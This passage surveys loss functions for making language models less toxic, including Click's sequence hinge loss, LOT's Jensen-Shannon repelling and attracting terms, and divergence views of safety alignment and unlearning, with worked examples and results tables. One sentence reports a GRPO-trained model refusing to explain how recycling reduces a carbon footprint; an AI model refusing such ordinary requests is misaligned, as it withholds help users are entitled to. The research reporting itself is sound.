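Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^-$ the negative continuation, $y^+$ the positive one and $\gamma$ the margin. The second term is the hinge loss that Noji and Takamura used for pairs of words, applied to whole texts. It equals the amount by which the positive's lead in log-probability falls short of $\gamma$. With a margin of 20, the positive has to become about 485 million times as probable as the negative. Because the probability of a reply is a product over all its tokens, this comes to an average factor of about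 2.7 per token for two replies of 20 tokens.

While the hinge loss is above zero, each step raises $\log P(y^+)$ and lowers $\log P(y^-)$. Lowering the log-probability of a text pushes down the logit of each of its tokens in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. If "are" has a probability of 0.6 and "fool" 0.3, the pushes are 0.4 and 0.7. Unlike unlikelihood training, Click therefore pushes harder on the less predictable word, which here is the insult. Pushes on shared opening words cancel, as in *COUNT*. But two independently sampled replies seldom match closely, so harmless words in the negative can still lose probability.

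The push on "fool" also gets stronger as the word becomes less probable. Without a margin to stop it, Click's loss could fall indefinitely as the model made the negative less and less probable.

### Forerunners in summarisation

The hinge loss on whole texts comes from work on summarisation. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested BART, a standard summarisation model of the time, on the best and worst of its own candidate summaries for each article, as measured by word overlap with a human summary. BART gave the better summary a higher probability only 54.8% of the time. *BRIO* then trained BART with a hinge loss on every pair of candidates, using a larger margin for candidates further apart in the ranking. This figure rose to 79.6%, and BART's summaries also overlapped more with the human ones.

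Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, called their version SLiC. One of their losses is the same hinge that Click uses, applied to random pairs of the model's candidates. The candidate more similar to a human-written text is the positive one, with similarity calculated from the model's own internal representations. They compared this hinge with three alternatives, including BRIO's. The hinge improved the overlap score by 4.3% over ordinary fine-tuning, and the alternatives improved it by 3.5% to 3.6%, so the form of the loss made little difference.

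Both methods need a reference text, which suits summaries better than conversation, where many different replies can be equally good. Zheng and colleagues replaced the reference with a yes-or-no label from a classifier, which makes the method usable for open-ended text but loses information. Similarity to a good summary partly reflects general quality, while a meaningless reply can be labelled "non-toxic" as easily as a thoughtful one. Keeping the text good therefore depends more on the ordinary language-modelling loss. That loss was essential even in BRIO, where a model that Liu and colleagues trained on the contrastive loss alone could still rank summaries but could no longer write them.

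*CONT* (An, Feng and colleagues, 2022) also contrasts a model's own predictions, but it applies the margin to vectors representing the texts rather than to probabilities. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps BRIO's loss and ranks candidate summaries partly by their similarity to one another, aiming to reduce invented details. An invented detail is presumably less likely than a fact to appear in several candidates.

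### Choosing the positive sample

Based on labels alone, any non-toxic continuation could serve as the positive example for a given toxic one. Click picks the most probable non-toxic continuation among those that are less probable than the toxic one.

Suppose the negative has a log-probability of −40, and the three positives have −30, −42 and −55. With a margin of 20, the rule picks the positive at −42, and the loss is $20 - 40 + 42 = 22$. The positive at −30 would give a loss of 10, and the one at −55 a loss of 35. Because all three losses are above zero, the initial gradient with respect to the two log-probabilities is the same for each. The size of the loss is how far the two log-probabilities still have to move relative to each other before the gradient becomes zero.

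The positive at −30 is already about 22,000 times as probable as the toxic negative, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that training the model to widen that gap leads to overfitting. The positive at −55 may be improbable because it is badly written, in which case raising its probability would make the model write worse. The positive at −42 is close to the negative in log-probability but ranks below it, when it should rank above.

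One weakness of this reasoning is that total log-probability also depends on length. A reply at −55 may be incoherent or just long. A thirty-token reply averaging −1.8 per token is more predictable than a twenty-token reply averaging −2.1, but its total is lower (−54 versus −42). BRIO corrects for length before comparing candidates.

Zheng and colleagues compared their rule with three others. In the table, the toxicity column gives the estimated chance of at least one toxic reply in 25, and the sentiment column gives the share of positive continuations after negative prompts. The diversity column comes from an experiment on repetition, in which a score of 1 would mean no repetition.

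| Positive sample | Toxicity | Perplexity (toxicity test) | Sentiment | Perplexity (sentiment test) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable below the negative (Click) | 8.4% | 6.48 | 85.8% | 57.43 | 0.72 |
| Any, at random | 10.5% | 6.48 | 84.0% | 82.24 | 0.43 |
| Any below the negative, at random | 10.5% | 6.87 | 83.8% | 73.98 | 0.39 |
| Least probable | 20.0% | 7.37 | 80.6% | 109.04 | 0.25 |

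For toxicity, the pairing rule adds only a small improvement. Random pairing already lowers the figure from 45.0% with clean fine-tuning to 10.5%, with the same perplexity as Click. For sentiment, the rule mainly lowers perplexity. The choice of positive makes a large difference to the attribute itself only in the repetition experiment. Choosing the least probable positive was the worst option in all three experiments, which supports the concern about poor text.

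### Results on provocative conversations

In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained the 365-million-parameter BlenderBot on the provocative conversations in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset and compared Click with unlikelihood training, CRINGE and DIRECTOR. They also included GeDi and DExperts, which adjust a model's probabilities during generation using two other models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text.

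The last column of the table gives how often human annotators found Click's reply less toxic, followed by how often they found the other method's reply less toxic. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | At least one toxic reply in 25 | Perplexity | Dist-2 | Less toxic: Click vs. this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 45.0% | 5.23 | 0.40 | not compared |
| Unlikelihood | 45.3% | 6.32 | 0.42 | 37% vs. 10% |
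| CRINGE | 43.7% | 9.06 | 0.42 | 36% vs. 11% |
| DExperts | 30.3% | 8.92 | 0.40 | 31% vs. 21% |
| GeDi | 18.7% | 7.10 | 0.14 | 22% vs. 18% |
| *DIRECTOR* | 16.4% | 7.93 | 0.26 | 21% vs. 20% |
| Click | 8.4% | 6.48 | 0.49 | |
| Click, two rounds | 5.6% | 7.71 | 0.47 | not compared |

Click had the lowest toxicity and the most varied replies. *DIRECTOR* had the next lowest toxicity, but its replies to a given prompt were much more alike, as were GeDi's.

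The human judgments clearly confirm Click's advantage over unlikelihood and CRINGE. They show almost no difference between Click and *DIRECTOR*, although *DIRECTOR*'s automatic toxicity figure is twice as high (16.4% versus 8.4%). The two results are compatible because these figures may mean that only 0.7% and 0.35% of individual replies are toxic, a difference too small to detect with 100 prompts.

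Annotators saw the largest difference in fluency between Click and CRINGE, preferring Click's reply in 24% of comparisons and CRINGE's in 19%. On relevance to the prompt, which Zheng and colleagues call topicality, no difference exceeded two percentage points. The annotators did not compare Click with clean fine-tuning, which had the lowest perplexity, so it is unclear whether the rise in perplexity from 5.23 to 6.48 reflects worse writing. Part of the rise may come from the greater variety of the replies, since varied text is harder to predict.

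Increasing either the weight $\alpha$ or the margin $\gamma$ reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity slightly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between suppressing negatives and preserving the model's general ability to write. Increasing the number of pairs per prompt from one to five generally did not reduce toxicity further, but it lowered perplexity. They suggest this is because the positives are the model's own high-probability replies, so training on more of them leads to more replies of that kind.

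A second round, in which the trained model writes new continuations and trains on them, reduced the chance of a toxic reply from 8.4% to 5.6%. It also raised perplexity from 6.48 to 7.71 and slightly reduced diversity. Further rounds would probably bring less, because the method runs short of negatives. On the training prompts, about five in every 20 replies from the original BlenderBot were toxic. If the trained model writes toxic replies to the training prompts about as often as to the test prompts, more than nine in ten training prompts would yield no toxic reply in 20 attempts, and so no pair to train on.

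*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this shortage directly. It proposes RePULSe, which adds a repelling term to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs. During training, the method shifts its sampling toward low-reward outputs and lowers their log-probability. It relies on the reinforcement-learning loss to maintain the quality of the replies, and uses no paired positive or margin.

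### Why CRINGE did well in one test and badly in another

The 43.7% figure is the chance that at least one of 25 replies is toxic, whereas Adolphs and colleagues counted single replies when they found 94.5% safe after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after two. This difference explains much of the gap between the results. If 94.5% of replies are safe, 25 independent replies have a 76% chance of including a toxic one, so 43.7% is not a bad result by that standard. Adolphs and colleagues also generated their replies with beam search, which looks for a highly probable reply, instead of sampling at random.

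The prompts and training also differed from those in CRINGE's original test. The prompts came from adversarial conversations, in which people deliberately looked for a chatbot's weak points, rather than from Wikipedia comments. Zheng and colleagues describe their version of CRINGE as contrastive learning on toxic samples, which appears to correspond to only the first round of CRINGE's training.

None of this explains why CRINGE and unlikelihood did hardly any better than clean fine-tuning in the same test. One plausible reason is that they trained on toxic replies from the dataset, while Click trained on replies that the model had just written. The experiment therefore changed both the loss and the negatives. Training CRINGE on the same sampled replies as Click would show how much of Click's advantage comes from ranking whole continuations.

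### Sentiment and repetition

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, to write either positive or negative continuations. The hardest case is a prompt whose tone is the opposite of the target. After negative prompts, 85.8% of Click's continuations were positive, compared with 43.8% for fine-tuning on positive sentences and 36.4% for DExperts. After positive prompts, 90.6% of Click's continuations were negative, compared with 38.3% for fine-tuning on negative sentences and 64.0% for DExperts. With neutral prompts, Click's advantage nearly disappeared, and DExperts was slightly better at producing negative text (96.2% against 95.4%).

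Click had higher perplexity than DExperts, at 57.4 against 45.8 for positive text and 51.5 against 45.9 for negative text. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a cheerful continuation of a gloomy sentence is unexpected. The human comparison supports this explanation. Annotators preferred the two methods about equally on fluency and topicality, but found Click's text more positive in 46% of comparisons and DExperts' text more positive in 20%.

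The third experiment, on repetition, labeled continuations with a diversity score instead of a classifier. The score was based on the share of repeated sequences of two, three and four tokens. A continuation counted as negative if it scored 0.75 or lower, and about 95% of human-written texts in the training set score higher than that. The model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. During testing, it always chose the most probable next token.

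| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.04 | 0.03 | 24.23 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 0.69 | 28.57 |
| Click | 0.72 | 0.93 | 31.80 |

MAUVE measures how closely the distribution of generated texts resembles that of human texts, with higher values for a closer match. It is a useful check because the diversity score was also used to label the training samples. Annotators preferred Click's text overall in 39% of comparisons with unlikelihood, and unlikelihood's in 25%.

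Perplexity here measures how well Click's model predicts text that people wrote, whereas in the toxicity and sentiment experiments it described the text Click produced. Click's model predicted the human text noticeably worse than the model with standard training did. Zheng and colleagues think the training spread the model's predictions over more tokens. This may be acceptable in exchange for better continuations, but it is a drawback for anyone who also needs accurate probabilities. Pairing rules that produced more diverse text also raised perplexity more. Choosing the least probable positive kept perplexity down to 25.62, but diversity reached only 0.25.

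### Errors that the classifier passes on

In the toxicity experiment, as in the first safety test of CRINGE, the same classifier labelled the training samples and graded the finished model, and its accuracy was only 82.1%. If it misses a toxic reply, that reply is treated as a positive sample, and the contrastive loss may make it more probable without the test detecting the problem. Human annotators, who did not depend on the classifier, preferred Click to unlikelihood and CRINGE. Their preference shows that a good part of the improvement is real, but it does not confirm the 8.4% figure.

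Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers may overrate toxicity when a prompt or reply mentions a minority identity. A friendly reply that mentions a gay couple could then be used as a negative sample and paired with a reply that avoids the subject. Training on that pair would teach the model to avoid the subject too, and the classifier would score the model as less toxic for doing so.

Zheng and colleagues cite their human evaluation in response to the classifier's limitations. The evaluation is some evidence that the gains are real, but it could easily miss this harm, because an evasive reply can be inoffensive, fluent and passably relevant. A better test would compare the model's replies to harmless prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

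### Later uses

Later studies have adapted this kind of loss to other tasks but have not repeated the toxicity experiment. In *CLHA*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. They cite the Click paper's warning against widening a gap that is already large. Their method skips pairs whose answers receive nearly equal scores from a reward model, which estimates human preferences.

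Their results also illustrate the margin's effect. On the harmlessness part of the test, a separate reward model gave the full method 63.1, the version without a margin 60.2 and the version without any contrastive loss 60.4, so the contrastive loss helped there only with a margin. The margin also had a drawback, as in Click, because it slightly reduced word overlap with the reference answers.

*Muffin* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the study closest to Click in its choice of models, is less encouraging. It aimed to make emotional-support chatbots give fewer unhelpful replies, such as ones that lack empathy or confront the user. Each of five models, including BlenderBot, wrote ten replies per conversation. A tuned Llama model labelled the replies, and a hinge loss contrasted the helpful ones with the unhelpful ones.

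When each model gave a single reply in the usual way, the share of helpful replies rose by 1.4 to 6.4 percentage points for all five models. Human annotators also found the new replies more helpful and slightly more fluent. When each model gave ten replies, the share rose from 64.5% to 73.8% for the basic BlenderBot and from 63.3% to 66.5% for a variant of it. For the other three models, it changed by less than 0.3 points.

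Wang and colleagues explain that the loss mainly makes helpful replies more probable and does little to eliminate unhelpful ones. A hinge loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so raising the probability of the positive reply satisfies it as well as lowering that of the negative one. A model's most probable reply can then improve while unhelpful ones remain among its less probable replies.

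Click did much better across 25 samples, and its larger margin may be one reason. In *Muffin* the margin is 0.01 per token, so a helpful reply of 20 tokens has to be only about 1.2 times as probable as an unhelpful one of the same length. In Click's sentiment and repetition experiments the margin was 15 for the whole text, or a factor of more than three million. A small margin may be enough for a chatbot that always gives its most probable reply, but it offers much weaker protection when replies are sampled at random.

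## Steering with divergence terms: the LOT method

Click can learn from a prompt only if the model generates both a toxic and a harmless reply to it. LOT, short for "Learn nOT to", removes this requirement by replacing the negative and positive texts with models. In *Learn What NOT to Learn*, Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one copy of a chatbot on safe text and another on toxic text. They then trained a third copy so that its predictions moved toward those of the safe copy and away from those of the toxic one.

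### Two frozen models as references

Training has four steps:

1. One copy of the model trains on safe replies and another on toxic replies. Their parameters then stay fixed.
2. The third copy, which is the one that people will eventually use, reads the beginning of a training text. The two frozen models read the same words.
3. Each model computes a probability for every possible next token. This gives three distributions: $P$ from the learning model, $S$ from the safe model and $T$ from the toxic model.
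4. The learning model takes a training step on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LOT}} = \xi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} - \gamma\,\mathrm{JS}(P, T) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(P, S)$$

The repelling term, with weight $\gamma$, lowers the loss as the model moves away from the toxic distribution. The attracting term, with weight $\lambda$, lowers the loss as the model approaches the safe distribution. Khalatbari and colleagues use the weights to keep any one term from dominating and to set how much coherence and relevance to give up for safety.

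They describe the method as steering the model through its hypothesis space. In the four-word example, this space contains every way of dividing a total probability of 1 among the four words that can follow "You are a". The toxic model and the safe model are two points in this space, and the two divergences measure how far the learning model is from each.

An earlier method, from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020), needed only the original model as a reference. It chose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original among all those that satisfy a given requirement. If the requirement is that no text contains an insult, the solution gives every insulting text a probability of zero and scales up the rest in proportion. This also makes nonsense such as "table" more probable, which LOT can avoid if the safe model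 gives nonsense a low probability.

LOT does not need a toxic counterpart to each safe reply, because a frozen model gives a distribution for any context. Even a prompt with a single recorded reply supplies a positive and a negative signal at every position. LOT still needs labelled data, since someone has to sort the training texts for the two reference models.

A distribution also carries more information than an observed word, because it assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes this argument for an attracting KL term that keeps a model close to a frozen, safety-trained version of itself. Training on a fixed refusal raises the probability of that refusal's tokens, whereas the frozen model's distribution also indicates how safe or unsafe other tokens are.

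### One training step

Suppose the three models give the probabilities below after "You are a". The last two rows show how much each divergence term changes each logit in a step of size 1, with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$.

| | friend | fool | genius | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Toxic model | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safe model | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
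| Change from the repelling term | +0.076 | −0.090 | +0.020 | −0.005 |
| Change from the attracting term | +0.059 | −0.084 | +0.035 | −0.011 |

The learning model starts about equally far from both references, with a JS divergence of 0.098 from the toxic model and 0.096 from the safe one. The two terms push in the same direction on every word. The step lowers the probability of "fool" from 0.30 to 0.25 and raises that of "friend" from 0.40 to 0.45. "Table", which rose slightly under unlikelihood training, falls slightly here, from 0.100 to 0.097, mainly because the safe model gives it a probability of only 0.05.

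With equal weights, the slope of the two terms combined, with respect to the probability of token $i$, is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P_i + T_i}{P_i + S_i}$$

If the frozen models assign the same probability to every token, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The two terms then cancel, and only the language-modelling loss affects the prediction. After "You", for example, both frozen models probably assign about the same probability to "are", so LOT has little effect on that word, whereas unlikelihood training penalises it. LOT mostly affects predictions in contexts such as "You are a", where the frozen models differ, and it needs no label for each word.

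The frozen models may also differ for reasons unrelated to toxicity. If the toxic replies in the data mention religion more often than the safe ones, the toxic model will give religious words a higher probability, and LOT will make them less probable along with insults. Unequal weights also make the cancellation incomplete.

The formula also implies that training would move the model past the safe one. For the probabilities in the table, the two divergence terms together are lowest when "friend" has a probability of 0.72, "genius" 0.28 and the other words 0. This is further from the toxic model than the safe model is. In principle, LOT can therefore produce a model less toxic than its safe reference, although the language-modelling loss limits how far it goes.

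### Why JS instead of KL

Khalatbari and colleagues chose the JS divergence because it is finite and symmetric. KL has no upper limit, so using it in a repelling term can also reward nonsense. Suppose the toxic model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion. If the learning model moved all its probability to that token, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, T)$ would reach 20.7, and subtracting it would greatly lower the loss even though the output would be useless. With JS, the reduction could not exceed 0.69.

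With the distributions in the other order, the KL push grows as the word disappears. Subtracting $\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, P)$ lowers the logit of "fool" by $T - P$, which starts at 0.4 and approaches 0.7. The JS push fades instead. Once "fool" is down to a probability of 0.001, with the other words sharing the rest in proportion, the JS push is only about 0.003. Training then mostly stops suppressing the word, but it also does little about insults that are already rare.

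An attracting term with the same weight removes much of the danger of KL. The difference between the two divergences is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, S) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, T) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{T_i}{S_i}$$

If both frozen models give a nonsense token a probability of one in a billion, the token adds nothing to this sum, so the model no longer gains by choosing it. The problem remains for tokens whose probabilities under the two frozen models differ by a large factor, which may happen by chance when both probabilities are tiny.

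### Results with BlenderBot-small

Khalatbari and colleagues tested LOT on single-turn conversations with BlenderBot-small, which has about 90 million parameters. The training set, drawn from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data that Zheng and colleagues also used, contains 69,274 utterances, of which 27,225 are offensive. LOT's language-modelling term used all of these utterances, including the offensive ones, so it raised the probability of some toxic replies while the divergence terms worked against them.

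The comparison included the original model, a version fine-tuned on all the data and a version fine-tuned on only the safe part. It also included Defender, which looks for the words that may have led to an unsafe reply, masks them in the conversation and generates the reply again. Khalatbari and colleagues adapted Defender to single-turn conversations. The toxicity scores come from a classifier in ParlAI, an open-source toolkit for dialogue research, and the last column gives the average number of distinct words in a reply.

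| Model | Perplexity | Toxicity score | Distinct words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.766 | 3.130 | 23.3 |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 15.671 | 2.825 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuned on safe data | 7.963 | 1.163 | 18.0 |
| Defender | 8.113 | 2.480 | 12.3 |
| LOT, repelling term only | 7.712 | 1.270 | 17.2 |
| LOT, attracting term only | 6.976 | 1.229 | 17.7 |
| LOT, both terms | 7.312 | 0.610 | 17.4 |
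| LOT, both terms with KL | 7.131 | 0.656 | 17.5 |

LOT's toxicity score was about a fifth of the original model's and a quarter of Defender's. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to four times, but the more demanding comparison is with fine-tuning on safe data, which is simpler and uses the same labels. LOT's toxicity was about half that of the fine-tuned model.

Most of the improvement in fluency comes from fine-tuning on safe data, not from LOT. Fine-tuning on safe data alone lowered perplexity from 14.766 to 7.963, 91% of the reduction that LOT achieved. Fine-tuning on all the data did not lower it. The remaining difference of 0.65 could just as easily mean that LOT's replies are slightly more predictable as that they are more fluent, although Khalatbari and colleagues describe LOT as improving both fluency and safety.

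### What each term contributes

Neither divergence term on its own did better than fine-tuning on safe data, which gave a toxicity score of 1.163. The score was 1.270 with only the repelling term and 1.229 with only the attracting term. Using both terms reduced it to 0.610.

Each term still had a large effect on its own. The models trained with a single term also learned from the offensive replies, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave a toxicity of 2.825. Each term more than halved that, which roughly made up for not filtering the data. This is expected of the attracting term, which by itself can at best reproduce its target, a model fine-tuned on safe text.

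The combination may do better because it pushes the learning model past its safe reference, as in the four-word example. The repelling term alone also moves the model away from toxic predictions, but it doesn't favour any particular way of doing so. The version with only that term had the highest perplexity of the four LOT versions, though the differences are small. Using both divergence terms but taking the language-modelling loss only from safe replies would help to separate these effects, and might well make the model even less toxic.

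Replacing JS with KL raised toxicity slightly, to 0.656, and lowered perplexity slightly, to 7.131. The theoretical case for JS is strongest when the repelling term is used alone, but Khalatbari and colleagues compared the two divergences only with both terms present. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether a KL repelling term used alone would damage the model.

### Human judgments and diversity

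Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared LOT's replies side by side with those of Defender and of the model fine-tuned on all the data. In their judgment, LOT was more than three times as safe as the fine-tuned model and nearly twice as safe as Defender. It was also almost five times as fluent as the fine-tuned model and nearly six times as fluent as Defender.

LOT won 60% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model on relevance to the prompt and was about level with Defender. It also did better than the fine-tuned model on engagingness, meaning how well a reply would keep someone in a long conversation, but the paper's discussion calls it comparable to Defender. The abstract is worded less carefully and reports rates of engagingness and fluency four to six times those of the baselines.

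These comparisons leave out the model fine-tuned on safe data, which had the second-best automatic scores, behind LOT. The human evaluation therefore confirms that LOT is better than two weaker competitors, but it doesn't show that the divergence terms improve on filtering the data.

LOT also used fewer distinct words per reply than the original model, 17.4 compared with 23.3. Khalatbari and colleagues suggest that part of the original's variety came from stock sentences that change the subject, which made up 10.2% of its replies and none of LOT's. These sentences can explain only a small part of the gap. The model fine-tuned on safe data also dropped, to 18.0, and if the original's other replies had averaged that many distinct words, its stock sentences would have needed about 70 each. The drop in both fine-tuned models makes it more likely that fine-tuning on this dataset led to shorter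 or plainer replies. The paper lists raising diversity among its aims for future work.

All of this evidence comes from one very small model and a handful of competitors, which did not include unlikelihood training, CRINGE or *DIRECTOR*. The scores also cannot be compared with Click's, because the two papers used different classifiers and different ways of counting. Whatever its scores, LOT has a practical advantage after training, when it needs only one of the three models that training requires in memory, whereas methods that use a toxic model during generation need it for every reply.

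### Push and pull on larger models

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) tested a similar combination on models with up to eight billion parameters, but applied it to the training data instead of the model's predictions. It addresses the common problem that a chatbot that normally refuses harmful requests may stop doing so after a customer fine-tunes it on new data, particularly if some of the data are harmful.

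The method weights each of the customer's examples so that the dataset as a whole moves closer to 50 trusted examples of the same task and further from 5,000 harmful ones. The distance is the earth mover's distance, or optimal transport distance, which is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into another. The amount of movement between two examples depends on how much the model's internal representations of them differ. The model then trains on the 80% of examples with the largest weights.

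In the main ablation, a tenth of the 5,000 customer examples were harmful. A language model rated the harmfulness of replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 0.426 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.441 with the push alone, 0.224 with the pull alone and 0.197 with both. The combination was best, as with LOT, but here the push didn't help on its own, and nearly all of the improvement came from the pull.

The two sets of reference examples also had different requirements. Replacing the harmful set with another made almost no difference (a score of 0.194), but replacing the trusted examples with general safe data raised the score to 0.543, which is worse than doing nothing. Between 10 and 50 trusted examples were enough if they came from the right task, while the harmful set had to be large to cover many kinds of harm. This suggests that a method like LOT may depend more on how well the safe model suits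 the intended use than on which toxic text trains the other model.

### A toxic model that helps to clean the data

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a toxic model at an earlier stage to help rewrite offensive training text. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on hate speech and prompted a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite the same texts without the toxicity. At each position, their algorithm measures the divergence between the two models' predictions, then lowers the logits of the words that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the larger model. It suppresses more words, and lowers their logits further, when the divergence is greater. The algorithm generates several rewrites and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

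Training other models on the rewritten texts lowered their chance of giving at least one toxic reply in 25, from 54% to 18% for GPT2-XL and from 59% to 16% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In an ablation on GPT2-XL with one rewrite per text, the chance was 48% when the larger model followed the instruction alone and 26% when the toxic model also guided it, so the toxic model's guidance accounted for most of the reduction.

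Output quality fell. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.46 to 18.42, and its Dist-2 score for diversity fell from 0.41 to 0.21. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the replies may have become more conservative or formulaic, and that their quality measures were mainly automatic. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, but the test is multiple-choice and does not measure writing quality.

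Shao and colleagues also tried several divergences and found little difference between them. Their method uses the divergence only to set the strength of the correction, so another measure that rises and falls in roughly the same places has much the same effect. The small difference between JS and KL in LOT seems to fit this, but the choice can matter much more when the divergence is the training objective.

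### Safety training as divergence estimation

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, showed that several standard safety training methods estimate a divergence between the distribution of desirable responses, $D^+$, and that of undesirable ones, $D^-$, although their inventors did not present them that way. According to Haldar and colleagues, KTO estimates the total variation distance, BCO estimates the JS divergence, and DPO estimates a divergence of its own.

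In LOT, each divergence is a distance between the learning model and one of its references. Here, the divergence is between the two kinds of response, and the model learns to tell them apart. Its score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the two together. The loss is lower when desirable responses have high scores and undesirable ones have low scores. Its minimum equals minus the divergence between $D^+$ and $D^-$, so the more distinct the two kinds of response are, the lower the loss can go.

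For the JS version, the trained model at this minimum is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{D^+(y \mid x)}{D^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and the safe and toxic models from the four-word example as $D^+$ and $D^-$, "friend" would have a probability of 0.77, "genius" 0.21, "table" 0.02 and "fool" 0.003. As with LOT, a word that both models give the same probability changes in probability only through renormalization, and the result again lies beyond the safe distribution, farther from the toxic one.

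The theory also explains why models' internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts move apart after safety training. Haldar and colleagues found that this separation was greater, and the models safer, when the training data contrasted compliance with refusal rather than only marking one answer as preferable. The advice is to choose negatives that differ from the positives in the attribute that matters.

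Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, compared six divergences within this framework. The table gives results for five of them and for DPO, on Qwen2.5 base models. An attack succeeds when the model complies with a harmful request from the SALAD benchmark. Robustness averages four safety measures, and utility averages three tests of general ability. Reverse KL is the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, while Hellinger and chi-squared are other ways of comparing the distributions using their ratio.

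| Objective | Attack success, 7B model | Robustness, 7B | Robustness, 1.5B | Utility, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.9% | 37.5 | 27.6 | 47.9 |
| KL | 56.5% | 53.7 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| JS | 54.0% | 57.8 | 61.2 | 48.1 |
| Hellinger | 38.7% | 65.2 | 74.8 | 48.5 |
| Chi-squared | 16.2% | 84.0 | 60.9 | 48.2 |
| Reverse KL | 8.8% | 80.6 | 80.0 | 47.1 |

JS was somewhat better than KL at both model sizes, but reverse KL was far better than either on attacks, with a small loss of utility. Chi-squared was best on the larger model but only average on the smaller one. In theory, all these objectives favour desirable responses, so the differences presumably come from how training proceeds with limited data. The paper doesn't recommend one divergence for all purposes, and the experiments give no strong reason to prefer JS.

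The same paper extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where training data consist of scores instead of labelled responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt. Those with above-average rewards represent the desirable distribution, and those with below-average rewards represent the undesirable one. This improved on the standard method, GRPO, in most mathematical tests, where a program can check the answers. It was much less reliable for safety, where the rewards came from another model that can be wrong. One model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. Adding labelled pairs to the training helped considerably. For the JS version on the 7B model, robustness rose from 47.0 to 64.8 and utility from 45.1 to 48.8.

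### JS losses in unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private details or dangerous instructions. Many methods do this by raising the model's loss on the unwanted text, a repelling term with no limit. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out that longer training of this kind severely damages the model's general ability. Such training also doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the model often writes random tokens.

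The JensUn method has two attracting terms and no repelling one. The first JS term pulls the model toward a fixed answer, "No idea", on questions about the unwanted knowledge. The second keeps it close to the original model on other questions.

Singh and colleagues explain the advantage of JS by looking at the beginning of training, when the model gives the first word of "No idea" a very low probability $q$. They measure the strength of each loss as the total size of its pushes on all the logits:

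$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{JS: } q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

If $q$ is 0.001, this is about 2.0 for KL and 0.007 for JS. At this point the model is still identical to the original, so the term that protects its other knowledge has no effect and can't counteract the large changes KL causes. In the paper's experiment, answer quality dropped early under KL and never recovered, while under JS it stayed about the same.

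JensUn reduced a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the unwanted facts to 0%, even though a fact counted as forgotten only if the model got every one of many rephrased questions wrong. Further training on unrelated material, which often undoes unlearning, mostly did not bring the facts back. LOT's attracting term also starts gently, so it does little for a good word to which the model assigns a very low probability.

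*A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) applies such losses to an image generator, comparing several divergences for removing the character R2-D2 while preserving C-3PO.

### A distance that takes account of meaning

JS and KL compare probabilities word by word, without accounting for what the words mean. If a model moved all its probability from "fool" to "idiot", the JS divergence would reach its maximum of 0.69, although the reply would be just as insulting. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) addressed this with a repelling term that uses the earth mover's distance between tokens. Moving probability between two words adds little to this distance if their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model, are similar. The model therefore has to move probability to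 words with different meanings to lower the loss substantially.

Calculating the distance exactly would be too slow, so Lu and colleagues use a simpler lower bound. They average the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, and push this average away from the embedding of the harmful token. Because every embedding has length 1, the squared distance can't exceed 4, so this repelling term is bounded, like the one in LOT.

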